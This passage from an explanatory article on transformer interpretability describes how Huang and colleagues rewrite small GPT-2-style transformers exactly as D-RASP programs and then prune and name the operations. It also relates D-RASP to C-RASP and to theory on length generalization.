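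*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that draws random weights until it finds a network that fits all its training examples. If a small C-RASP program solves the task, the number of examples this learner needs grows in proportion to the network's width, rather than to the square of the width, as a standard argument would give. The result is purely theoretical and applies only to test inputs drawn the same way as the training inputs.

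Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the two questions and found that a few long strings can be more useful for training than many short ones. Short random strings rarely trigger all the behaviour that matters at greater lengths. Suppose the strings use a two-letter alphabet and the critical length for a task is 10. By their bound, training on strings of up to 10 letters could take 1,024 times as many examples as training on very long strings. With strings of up to 20 letters, the factor drops to about 1.7. Longer strings also worked better in their experiments.

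The theory now covers models that write out intermediate steps, as in the parity experiment. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed that with a fixed vocabulary, steps that C-RASP can express solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains everything standard transformers can compute without intermediate steps. It also contains parity, so the result is consistent with the experiment's success. If the vocabulary can grow with the problem, the model can give every memory location its own label, like the labels on the bits, and learn to simulate any computer program in a way that generalizes. This second result uses C\*-RASP, which extends C-RASP to unlimited vocabularies. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) also connects C\*-RASP to length generalization.

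### From behaviour to mechanism

All these results relate whether a program exists to how a model answers, but they do not establish that a trained model runs the program. The idealized learner selects a transformer by its outputs and its complexity score, and a transformer with a low score may not be readable. Zhou and colleagues described their conjecture as a claim about behaviour. They reported some evidence that their counting models followed the expected algorithm, but left the general question to future work.

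In 2026, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried to find the programs inside generalizing models by translating trained models into D-RASP, part of which is equivalent to C-RASP.

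## Rewriting a trained transformer exactly as a program, 2026

Huang and colleagues recover a program from a transformer trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the entire network as a program that computes the same thing, then cut this program down and look for simple descriptions of what remains.

The rewriting stage follows from algebra, given one assumption about layer normalization, and requires no search. It applies to transformers built like GPT-2, which add a position embedding to each token embedding. Current language models typically encode position in other ways, but Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it.

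### D-RASP

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), has two kinds of variable. An activation variable holds a vector for each position, and a selector holds a score for each pair of positions. Every program starts with two activation variables:

$$
\text{token}(i)_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if position } i \text{ holds the } j\text{th token of the vocabulary}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad
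\text{pos}(i)_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i=j\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

If the vocabulary is a, b, c and the input is "cab", then `token` at position 1 is (0, 0, 1) and `pos` at position 1 is (1, 0, 0).

`select` scores how strongly position $i$ should read from position $s$, where $s$ is either $i$ or an earlier position. It takes a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$:

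$$
\alpha(i,s)=v_q(i)^\top A\,v_k(s)
$$

When both variables are `token`, the product is the entry of $A$ in the row for the token at $i$ and the column for the token at $s$. A shorter form, $\alpha(i,s)=b\,v_k(s)$, uses a row vector $b$ and depends only on the key.

`aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, applies a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average a variable $w$:

$$
v(i)=\sum_{s\le i}a_{is}\,w(s),\qquad
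a_{is}=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s)+\dots+\alpha_r(i,s)\big)}{\sum_{s'\le i}\exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s')+\dots+\alpha_r(i,s')\big)}
$$

`element_wise_op` applies a function $f$ at each position separately, as an MLP does:

$$
v(i)=f\big(v_1(i),\dots,v_r(i)\big)
$$

`project` turns a variable into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the program adds these scores to make its prediction:

$$
p(i)=A\,v(i),\qquad \text{prediction}(i)=\Phi\big(p_1(i)+\dots+p_r(i)\big)
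$$

Here $\Phi$ is a softmax if there is one right answer. If several tokens may come next, as in a formal language, $\Phi$ is a sigmoid, which gives each token its own value between 0 and 1. `project` can also add a constant vector that favours some tokens on every input.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is a and b, and the matrix $A$ has $\log 3$ (about 1.10) where the query and key are the same token and 0 elsewhere. On the input "aba", the query at the third position has scores of $\log 3$, 0 and $\log 3$ with the three keys. The exponentials are 3, 1 and 3, so the attention weights are 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Aggregating `token` gives (6/7, 1/7), the share of attention on each letter. Aggregating `pos` gives (3/7, 1/7, 3/7), the attention weights themselves.

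These uneven weights, which RASP and C-RASP lack, let D-RASP copy a trained head exactly. However, D-RASP allows any numbers in $A$ and any function for $f$, so writing a model in D-RASP doesn't by itself make the model understandable.

### The linear layer norm assumption

The division in layer normalization is an obstacle to exact translation. If the standard deviation is 2 on one input and 4 on another, the same token embedding counts half as much on the second input. A table of attention scores would then need different numbers for different inputs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) separates layer normalization into a fixed linear map and a factor that varies with the input. The factor scales everything a given part reads by the same amount, so it doesn't change which inputs matter most to that part. But it makes the strength of a path uncertain at every step, and the uncertainty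 accumulates over several layers.

Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

$$
\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
(x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta
$$

A model satisfies the linear layer norm assumption if using some fixed $\gamma'$ for each layer normalization leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues train these constants to reproduce the original model's predictions. They count the assumption as satisfied if, for at least 90% of inputs, the altered model matches the original's prediction at every scored position.

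They based the assumption on work with language models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) removed layer normalization from GPT-2 small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights. It replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced one normalization at a time and trained the model for some steps after each. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) instead changed all the normalizations together, blending gradually from the usual calculation to a fixed one.

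The table gives each model's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The first column of losses is for models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their normalization.

| Model | Normalization kept | Removed by Baroni and colleagues | Removed by Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
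| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

The losses rose by less than 0.07, but longer fine-tuning did not close the gap in Baroni and colleagues' experiments. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reported an increase of 0.0087 after removing all 25 normalizations from a model the size of GPT-2 small. That model also had a different attention function and different neurons, chosen to make its circuits easier to check by formal proof.

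Removing normalization has side effects. Baroni and colleagues found that their models were overconfident, and that some neurons that regulate confidence in the original GPT-2 no longer had any effect. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. A few sequences caused nearly all of this gap, since the median loss was 1.09 for the altered model and 1.01 for the original. Kanavalau and colleagues explain that the last normalization, just before the output, is the hardest to remove because it fixes the scale of the final vector. Without it, training can lower the loss simply by enlarging the logits whenever the model is right. They controlled this with a penalty that holds the scale near a target.

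Without normalization, contributions to the output add up exactly, which makes the model easier to analyze. Baroni and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2 small directly changes the correct token's logit, treating the final normalization as fixed. The average error was about half the size of the true effect in the original model and zero in the model without normalization.

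These experiments support the assumption only indirectly. Fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so it produces a new model that works without normalization. Huang and colleagues have a stricter requirement: the existing model must keep its outputs when only the constants change. Baroni and colleagues presented their work again at ICLR 2026 as *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and dropped an earlier statement that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. They also list removing normalization from models beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. In Huang and colleagues' own small models, the assumption usually held when the model generalized to longer inputs, with some exceptions among the formal languages.

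Once the constants are in place, layer normalization becomes $Lx+\beta$, with

$$
L=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma')\Big(I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)
$$

where $d$ is the length of $x$. The matrix in brackets subtracts the mean, and the diagonal matrix does the scaling. An analyst can replace $Q$ with $QL$, $K$ with $KL$, and so on, until no separate normalization is left. The constant $\beta$ is also harmless. Added to a key, it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the softmax ignores. Added to a query, it creates a score that depends only on the key, which is why D-RASP has the shorter form of `select`.

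### Translating a single layer

With normalization absorbed into the weights, the residual stream at position $i$ starts as

$$
y_i=E\,\text{token}(i)+P\,\text{pos}(i)
$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings and $P$ the position embeddings. An attention head scores a pair of positions by $(Qy_i)^\top(Ky_s)$. Substituting the sum for both $y_i$ and $y_s$ and multiplying out gives four terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
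(Qy_i)^\top(Ky_s)={}&\text{token}(i)^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top KE)\;\text{token}(s)\\
&+\text{token}(i)^\top\,(E^\top Q^\top KP)\;\text{pos}(s)\\
&+\text{pos}(i)^\top\,(P^\top Q^\top KE)\;\text{token}(s)\\
&+\text{pos}(i)^\top\,(P^\top Q^\top KP)\;\text{pos}(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term is a `select`. A head that attends to a copy of the current token would have high values on the diagonal of the token–token matrix. A head that always attends to the preceding position would have high values just off the diagonal of the position–position matrix.

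The head then averages the stream with its attention weights and multiplies the result by $V$. A matrix can move outside an average, so the output splits as well:

$$
\sum_{s\le i}a_{is}V y_s=VE\,a_1(i)+VP\,a_2(i)
$$

Here $a_1$ is the aggregate of `token` and $a_2$ the aggregate of `pos`, both with the same attention weights. The MLP's output cannot be divided in this way because the MLP is nonlinear. It takes all four variables together, reconstructs the stream from them, and returns a new vector $m$. After the layer, the stream is

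$$
y_i=E\,\text{token}(i)+P\,\text{pos}(i)+VE\,a_1(i)+VP\,a_2(i)+m(i)
$$

Multiplying each term by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives its share of the logits. The complete program for a transformer with one layer and one head therefore has 13 lines. It is written here without the constant terms that come from $\beta$ and other biases:

```
 1. s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=EᵀQᵀKE)
 2. s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=EᵀQᵀKP)
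 3. s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=PᵀQᵀKE)
 4. s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=PᵀQᵀKP)
 5. a1 = aggregate(v=token, s=s1+s2+s3+s4)
 6. a2 = aggregate(v=pos,   s=s1+s2+s3+s4)
 7. m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2, func=MLP)
 8. logits1 = project(token, op=UE)
 9. logits2 = project(pos,   op=UP)
10. logits3 = project(a1,    op=UVE)
11. logits4 = project(a2,    op=UVP)
12. logits5 = project(m,     op=U)
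13. prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

Lines 1 to 6 are the attention head, line 7 is the MLP, and the remaining lines are the output. Lines 8 and 9 carry the original embeddings to the output, bypassing the head and the MLP.

### Why the matrices become readable

Suppose the model has 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 26 letters. Its matrices $E$, $Q$, $K$ and $U$ all have rows or columns for hidden coordinates with no meaning of their own. The product $E^\top Q^\top KE$ sums over these coordinates, leaving a 26-by-26 table. The entry in row "q" and column "u" is the attention score for a "u" when the current letter is "q". Similarly, an entry of $UVE$ is how much attending to one letter raises the logit of another.

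Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already used several of these products to study attention heads. Huang and colleagues include every product the model needs, so the tables and the MLP together reproduce the model's logits exactly. The table entries already include any interference between two letters whose embeddings share dimensions, so this overlap does not obscure the tables.

The program's length also doesn't depend on the number of hidden dimensions. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually used one formula per coordinate of the residual stream, so a wider model needed more formulas, most of which nobody could interpret. Huang and colleagues obtained matching programs from a 256-dimensional model that finds the most frequent letter and a 16-dimensional model that finds the most frequent bit.

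MLPs are the exception, because the variable `m` still has one coordinate per hidden dimension and line 7 contains the whole MLP as an unexplained function. If the output of one MLP passes through an attention head into another MLP, the hidden coordinates could remain in the final program. Huang and colleagues did not see this in the programs they recovered.

### Deeper models

In a deeper model, each head uses all the existing variables the way the first head uses `token` and `pos`. Huang and colleagues identify a variable by its path, which consists of a starting point (the tokens, the positions or the output of an MLP) and the heads that the information has passed through.

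A second layer with one head, placed on top of the 13-line model, can read the five variables `token`, `pos`, `a1`, `a2` and `m`. The head's score therefore splits into 25 terms, one for each pairing of a query variable with a key variable, and its output splits into five aggregates. The term with `token` as the query and `a1` as the key has the matrix $E^\top Q_2^\top K_2V_1E$ (subscripts give the layer), which is another table of tokens by tokens. If the first head always reads the preceding position, `a1` holds the preceding token. High values on the diagonal would then mean that the second head attends to positions where the preceding token is the same as the query position's token.

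The translation theorem states that any GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies the linear layer norm assumption exactly has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input, and that one can calculate the program from the weights. The proof shows that the stream after each layer $l$ is a weighted sum of variables:

$$
y_i^{(l)}=\sum_{v}M_v\,v(i)
$$

The matrix $M_v$ starts as $E$ for tokens, $P$ for positions or the identity matrix for an MLP output. Each head on the variable's path then multiplies it by that head's $V$.

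The proof is by induction on the layers. The formula holds for the input, where the only variables are `token` and `pos`. If it holds before a layer, one can substitute the sum into each head's attention score and multiply out, as in the single-layer case. The terms add up to the true score, so the softmax gives the true attention weights. Averaging the sum with these weights is the same as averaging each term and adding the results, so the head's output is again a weighted sum of variables. The MLP then adds one new variable. The formula therefore holds after the layer too, and multiplying the stream after the last layer by $U$ gives the logits.

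The program exactly matches only the version of the model with fixed normalization constants, and it can differ from the original model where those constants approximate the original normalization poorly. The theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights, provided its normalization is linear, so the existence of a D-RASP program is not evidence that training produced an algorithm.

### Sixteen million lines

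The program grows very quickly with depth because every head creates a new version of every variable. A layer with $H$ heads multiplies the number of variables by $1+H$, counting the originals. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions with one input each, since these are easier to interpret, and this doubles the number again. If $n_l$ is the number of variables after layer $l$, then

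$$
n_0=2,\qquad n_l=2(1+H)\,n_{l-1}
$$

For a model with $\ell$ layers, the number of lines is

$$
\sum_{l=1}^{\ell}\Big[H\big(n_{l-1}^2+n_{l-1}\big)+(1+H)\,n_{l-1}\Big]+n_\ell+2
$$

The squared term counts the `select` lines, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. The next terms count the `aggregate` and `element_wise_op` lines. The formula ends with one `project` line per variable, a constant and the prediction. For one layer with four heads, it gives 16 + 8 + 10 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines. With four such layers, it gives 16,201,616:

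| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines | `aggregate` lines | `element_wise_op` lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The output adds 20,002 lines. The `select` lines for the last layer make up nearly 99% of the program. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, so the number of pairs grows a hundredfold.

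Most of this length comes from splitting the MLPs, which the theorem does not require. Splitting is also an approximation, because Huang and colleagues have to train the separate functions to imitate the original MLP. With the MLPs left whole, the same counting routine gives 38 lines for the one-layer model and 331,700 for the four-layer one. For the model with one layer and one head, it gives 14 lines instead of 13 because it counts the constant. Even with whole MLPs, the exact program for a small four-layer model is far too long to read. With split MLPs, a model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads would have more than $10^{17}$ variables.

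### How D-RASP relates to C-RASP

C-RASP, the counting language used to predict length generalization, works with whole numbers and true-or-false values, whereas D-RASP works with decimals. Huang and colleagues nevertheless proved that a restricted form of D-RASP can produce exactly the same next-token predictions as C-RASP. The restricted form has three conditions:

- The program does not use `pos`.
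- Every entry in the matrices and vectors of `select` and `project` is either $-\infty$ or the logarithm of a positive fraction.
- Each `aggregate` and `element_wise_op` rounds its results down to a fixed number of binary digits.

Rounding limits each variable to finitely many values, so a C-RASP program can use a separate true-or-false condition for each value. Per-position functions then become lookup tables. The condition on logarithms makes attention a matter of counting. In the earlier example, where matching tokens score $\log 3$ and others score 0, suppose the current letter is an "a" and the input so far contains $x$ a's and $y$ b's. The share of attention on "a" is

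$$
\frac{3x}{3x+y}
$$

This share is at least 3/4 exactly when $x\ge y$, which C-RASP can check by comparing two counts. The same method works for any threshold that is a fraction.

In the opposite direction, D-RASP has to reproduce C-RASP's comparisons of counts. To test whether a string has at least as many a's as b's, a D-RASP program can write 1 at every "a" and −1 at every "b", average them with equal attention, and check that the average is not negative. For "abb" the average is −1/3, so the test fails. Rounding down keeps even a tiny negative average from becoming zero.

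Trained weights won't be exact logarithms of fractions, but some fraction has a logarithm as close as desired to any given weight, and real computers do round their results. The ban on `pos` is a more serious restriction. C-RASP programs can run on inputs of any length, but `pos` has one coordinate for each position up to the model's maximum length, so a program that uses it cannot run on longer inputs. Many of the programs that Huang and colleagues later recovered do not use `pos`, and others often use it only to find nearby positions or repeating patterns, much as the extended version of C-RASP allows.

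The equivalence does not limit a program's length. A D-RASP program with millions of lines can meet all three conditions, but Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about length generalization concerns short programs. To test the conjecture on a trained model, Huang and colleagues had to find out how many of the program's lines the model's predictions depend on.

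## Pruning the program and naming its operations

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program, because training a separate mask for each of 16 million lines would take too much memory. They begin with a coarse graph in which one edge stands for many lines, prune it, and expand only what is left. They do this in three stages, pruning edges between components, then paths through the network, and finally individual products of a query and a key. Then they try to replace each remaining operation with a simple, named one.

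### How closely the program must match

At each step they measure a program's match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same predictions as the original model at every scored position. The scored positions are those that counted towards the training loss. In a copying task, these are all the tokens of the copy. In finding the most frequent letter, the answer is the only scored position. On formal languages, the program and the model must agree at every position about which symbols may come next. The test inputs are random strings of up to 150 tokens, three times the longest training length.

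Decompilation counts as successful if at least one program reaches 90% match accuracy, meaning it matches the model on 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues then keep the shortest program that does. The threshold, which they say they chose by common sense, is much stricter for some tasks than for others. If a task has 100 scored positions and errors are independent, a program has to agree with the model at 99.9% of positions to match it on 90% of inputs. If the answer is a single 0 or 1, the program can differ on one answer in ten, and guessing would already match about half the time. Because match accuracy compares the program with the model, a program that matched on every input would repeat the model's mistakes.

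### Stage 1: edges between components

The first graph is the usual component graph from circuit research, except that the token embeddings and the position embeddings are separate nodes. Huang and colleagues train the masks with uniform gradient sampling and optimal ablation, the methods of Li and Janson, to minimize

$$
\mathbb{E}_{X,\alpha}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M^{a^*,\alpha}(X)\big)+\lambda\sum_k\theta_k
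$$

The first term compares the original model's predictions $M(X)$ with those of the pruned model, given the replacement vectors $a^*$ and the randomly drawn mixing coefficients $\alpha$. In the second term, $\theta_k$ is the probability of keeping edge $k$, so the sum is the expected number of edges kept. For example, three edges with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an expected count of 1.5. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per edge. Training stops once every probability has stayed below about 0.27 or above about 0.73 for 1,000 steps, or after 5,000 steps in total.

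Li and Janson trained a separate replacement vector for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more for all later positions. Huang and colleagues trained a single vector per node and used it at every position. This suits a program that has to work on inputs of many lengths. It also prevents the replacement from passing position information to later layers, which vectors that varied by position could do even after pruning had removed the position embeddings.

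In the same run, they train one constant for each node that reads from the stream, to replace the division in layer normalization. Stage 1 therefore also tests the linear layer norm assumption against the same 90% criterion.

### Stage 2: paths

A surviving edge can still carry several variables. If a head's value input includes both `token` and `pos`, its output contains an aggregate of each, and a later node may need only one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore replace each edge from a head with a set of paths, one for each input to the head's value. They run the head once per path with the same attention weights, and the results sum to the original output.

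They illustrate this with a two-layer model with one head per layer. In the table, an arrow shows the direction of information flow, and "split" means that they also divided the MLP, as explained below. The second layer's MLP is missing because stage 1 removed it.

| Receiving node | Inputs after stage 1 | Expanded and split for stage 2 | Inputs after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| head 0, query | pos | pos | pos |
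| head 0, key | pos | pos | pos |
| head 0, value | token | token | token |
| MLP 0 | token; head 0 | token; token→head 0 | token; token→head 0 |
| head 1, query | MLP 0 | token→MLP 0; token→head 0→MLP 0 | both paths |
| head 1, key | MLP 0 | token→MLP 0; token→head 0→MLP 0 | both paths |
| head 1, value | head 0; MLP 0 | token→head 0; token→MLP 0; token→head 0→MLP 0 | token→head 0→MLP 0 |
| output | head 1 | the three paths above, each continued through head 1 | token→head 0→MLP 0→head 1 |

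(The printed example leaves out the path token→MLP 0 into head 1's value, although the stated rule produces it. Stage 2 removes it here in any case.)

In this stage, Huang and colleagues train new masks and replacement vectors for paths. They also train a constant for each receiving node and always add it to the node's input. This constant replaces the many fixed terms that the graph leaves out, such as the biases of earlier layers and the vectors that replaced edges in stage 1.

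### Splitting the MLPs

An MLP mixes all its inputs, so without splitting, a path could not be traced back through it to the tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore try to replace each MLP with a sum of smaller functions that each read one variable:

$$
f(v_1,\dots,v_r)\approx f_1(v_1)+\dots+f_r(v_r)
$$

Each $f_j$ is a new MLP, trained together with the others so that the model's outputs stay the same. In the example, the first-layer MLP becomes two functions, one of the current token and one of the tokens that head 0 collected. The second layer can then use either result without the other.

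The replacement works only if the inputs contribute separately to the output. Suppose an MLP has to return a high value when exactly one of two bits is 1, and a low value otherwise. Then $f_1(0)+f_2(1)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(0)$ must both be high, while $f_1(0)+f_2(0)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(1)$ must both be low. This is impossible because the two high values have the same total as the two low values. If splitting makes the program disagree with the model too often, Huang and colleagues leave the MLPs whole. In the final programs, 88% of MLP operations have a single input.

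### Stage 3: query–key products

Only now do Huang and colleagues multiply out the attention scores, so that each pair of a query variable and a key variable has its own `select` line and its own mask. In the example, head 0 has one pair and head 1 has four. Written as a program, the expanded graph is

```
 1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
 2. s2 = select(k=pos)
 3. a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2, v=token)
 4. m1 = element_wise_op(token)
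 5. m2 = element_wise_op(a1)
 6. s3 = select(q=m1, k=m1)
 7. s4 = select(q=m1, k=m2)
 8. s5 = select(q=m2, k=m1)
 9. s6 = select(q=m2, k=m2)
10. s7 = select(k=m1)
11. s8 = select(k=m2)
12. a2 = aggregate(s=s3+s4+s5+s6+s7+s8, v=m2)
13. logits1 = project(a2)
14. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The counting formula for split MLPs gives 132 lines for the full program of a model of this shape. Stage 3 can shorten the 14-line program further by removing any of the eight `select` lines, and it leaves the other operations unchanged.

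Lines 2, 10 and 11 use the shorter form of `select`, which has a key but no query. The reason is the same as for the constant $\beta$ in layer normalization. A product with a constant key doesn't affect the softmax and can be removed, but a product with a constant query still gives a score that varies with the key. For instance, a head might favour the start of the sequence whatever the current token is.

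Huang and colleagues therefore set a pruned product to zero and give each key variable an additional term of its own. The score for reading from position $s$ at position $i$ becomes

$$
\sum_{r} m_r\, q_r(i)^\top k_r(s)+\sum_{u} m'_u\, b_u^\top k_u(s)
$$

where $q_r$ and $k_r$ are the query and key vectors of one pair, $m_r$ and $m'_u$ are masks, and $b_u$ is a trained vector that stands in for the missing query. Each mask has the same value for all pairs of positions. A line therefore stays or goes as a whole, and the program remains valid for every input length.

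### Setting the penalty

Each stage has its own $\lambda$. Raising it makes the program shorter but less accurate, so Huang and colleagues try many values. For stage 1, they take the range of match accuracy upward from that of a model with all attention and MLPs removed, divide it into ten intervals, and search for a $\lambda$ that gives an accuracy in each. If they have one result above an interval and one below it, they try the geometric mean of the two $\lambda$ values, such as 0.01 for 0.001 and 0.1. Otherwise, they multiply or divide the nearest known value by five.

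They then keep the runs that no other run beats on both size and accuracy. They take some of these to stage 2, and the best results of stage 2 to stage 3. If no run in stage 1 reaches 70%, they give up on the model. On the project's website, *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues let readers open the programs at different points along the trade-off between size and accuracy and inspect each line.

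### Naming the MLPs

The pruned program still contains MLPs and large tables of numbers. Huang and colleagues compare each MLP with a library of simple functions, which they call primitives. These are the ones for a single input:

| Primitive | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | the input unchanged | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) stays the same |
| Sharpen | every entry raised to the power 2, 3 or 5, then rescaled to add up to 1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) with power 2 |
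| Harden | 1 for the largest entry and 0 for the rest | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0) |
| Is-pure | 1 for an entry above a threshold between 0.7 and 0.95, and an extra entry that is 1 if there is none | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 0–1 balance | the lead of 1s over 0s and of 0s over 1s, each raised to a small power, and an extra entry for the remainder | 55% 1s and 45% 0s becomes (0.98, 0, 0.02) with power 0.01 |

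The library has two more operations for MLPs that could not be split. One keeps only a single input. The other is a Cartesian product, which has an entry for every combination of input values. If each of two inputs is either "a" or "b", the product has four entries and marks the one for the pair that occurred.

To test a primitive, they run the model and collect 20,000 examples of the MLP's input and output, leaving out outputs that have no effect on the result. They apply the primitive to the inputs, which gives vectors $w$. The MLP's outputs $v$ are in the hidden coordinates of the residual stream, so a matrix $C$ has to translate between the two. They fit it by least squares:

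$$
C=\arg\min_C\ \lVert v-Cw\rVert_F^2 = v\,w^{+}
$$

Here $v$ and $w$ hold all the examples side by side, and $w^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $w$, so the solution takes one calculation and no training. They then replace the MLP's output with $Cw$ and measure the match accuracy of the whole program. A primitive can pass with a poor fit if the errors do not change any predictions. After a primitive passes, they multiply $C$ into the later matrices applied to the MLP's output. `project(v, A)` becomes `project(w, AC)`, and the columns of the new matrix correspond to letters or positions again.

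They try the no-op first, because it removes a nonlinear step from the program, and accept it if its match accuracy is above 92%. Otherwise they test every primitive in the library and choose the one with the highest accuracy, after adding one percentage point to the no-op's score. If none reaches 90%, the MLP stays unnamed, and so does any later MLP on the same path, because its input no longer has a known meaning.

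### Naming the matrices

The matrices in `select` and `project` have their own library:

| Primitive | Effect in a `select` |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | attend to the same token or position |
| Shifted diagonal | attend one or two places back |
| Every second or third | attend between positions that are multiples of 2 or 3 |
| To a special token | attend to a marker, such as the start of the sequence |
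| Decreasing or increasing | favour the first or the last entries |
| Zeros | no preference |

Huang and colleagues multiply these matrices by 10,000 so that the softmax after them is nearly all-or-nothing. If a matrix has a row for each token, they choose one primitive for ordinary tokens and another for special tokens, since models often treat the two differently. For `project` they allow only the diagonal, the end marker and zeros, reasoning that tokens have no natural order.

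The method replaces the matrices with primitives one at a time, starting with the lowest layer. For each matrix, it accepts the first primitive that keeps match accuracy at 95% or more of its value after pruning, which is about 89% for a program at 94%. If several primitives pass, the name a matrix gets could depend on the order in which they are tried.

If nothing in the library fits, they simplify the matrix. They first train the remaining matrices with a penalty on entry size, which pushes unneeded entries to zero. Then they switch to a penalty on each entry's distance from the nearest whole number. A row of 3.2, 0.04 and −1.9 might end up as 3, 0 and −2. If match accuracy falls below 91% of its value after pruning, they stop training and go back to the last version above that limit.

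The main loss in this step is the original task loss, which rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model. Because the original models are nearly always correct, training on this loss can also make a program agree with its model more often. In the program for brackets nested up to 12 deep, match accuracy rose from 92% to 99%, although none of its five learned matrices matched a primitive. However, the entries in a learned matrix are no longer simply products of the model's own weights.

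### Inspecting an unnamed MLP

For an MLP without a name, Huang and colleagues show its effect on sample inputs. The input is readable if it is, for example, a list of how often each letter has occurred. To make the output readable, they follow it along its path to the end of the program. If the path leads to the prediction, they multiply the MLP's output by the $V$ matrix of every later head and then by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for each token and shows which inputs raise which token's score. If the path ends in a `select`, they calculate the attention scores between sample queries and keys, group similar queries, and show which keys score highest for each group.

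A common shortcut, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector directly by the unembedding matrix. This can mislead if the component that produced the vector works mainly through later heads, because the result shows a side effect on the direct path to the output. Following the path that remains after pruning avoids this error.

The inspection is valid if the path has no later MLP, since the later heads only average and multiply. If there is another MLP, every head between the two must put all its attention on one position. Suppose the second MLP tests whether a number exceeds 0.5, and a head averages the values 0 and 0.8 from two positions. The second MLP receives 0.4 and returns 0. Testing the two values separately gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, so effects computed for single positions would be wrong for the mixture. The software checks this condition and prints a warning if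 it isn't met.

### Accuracy by stage and the reading left to people

Averaged over the models that Huang and colleagues could decompile, match accuracy was 93% after stages 1 and 2, and 95% after both stage 3 and the naming steps. Simplifying the programs therefore reduced average accuracy little, if at all. Accuracy can rise slightly because the procedure trains new constants along the way. These averages exclude the models that could not be decompiled, so they don't measure how often the method works.

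Naming the operations made some programs less accurate. Two of the 22 programs printed in the paper end below the 90% criterion. One, which finds the most frequent bit in three interleaved strings, fell from 92% to 80%, and one of two programs for counting fell from 94% to 86%. The limits for matrices are relative to the pruned program, so these steps don't guarantee that the final version reaches 90%.

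The library has names for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. People still have to interpret the rest. This is often easy for matrices, because the rows and columns have labels and most of the clutter is gone. In one counting program, a reader can see at a glance that an unnamed matrix maps each number to the next one. It has no name only because the library does not allow shifted diagonals in `project`.

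MLPs take more work because their inputs are often proportions. No finite table can list every case, so a reader has to guess the rule from samples. The printed code can also look more finished than it is. After an unnamed MLP, the `project` line usually contains just the diagonal, because the inspection step has moved the real output matrix into the MLP. The accompanying plots show the line's actual content.

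Match accuracy does not test a person's interpretation of those plots, because the program still runs the trained MLP, not the person's description of it. For example, Huang and colleagues describe the MLP in their sorting program as hardening its input, but the harden primitive did not replace it. The MLP also has to produce the end marker when no larger number is left, which the primitive does not do. They suggest adding new primitives after such inspections, which would let match accuracy test a person's description.

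## The programs recovered from small transformers

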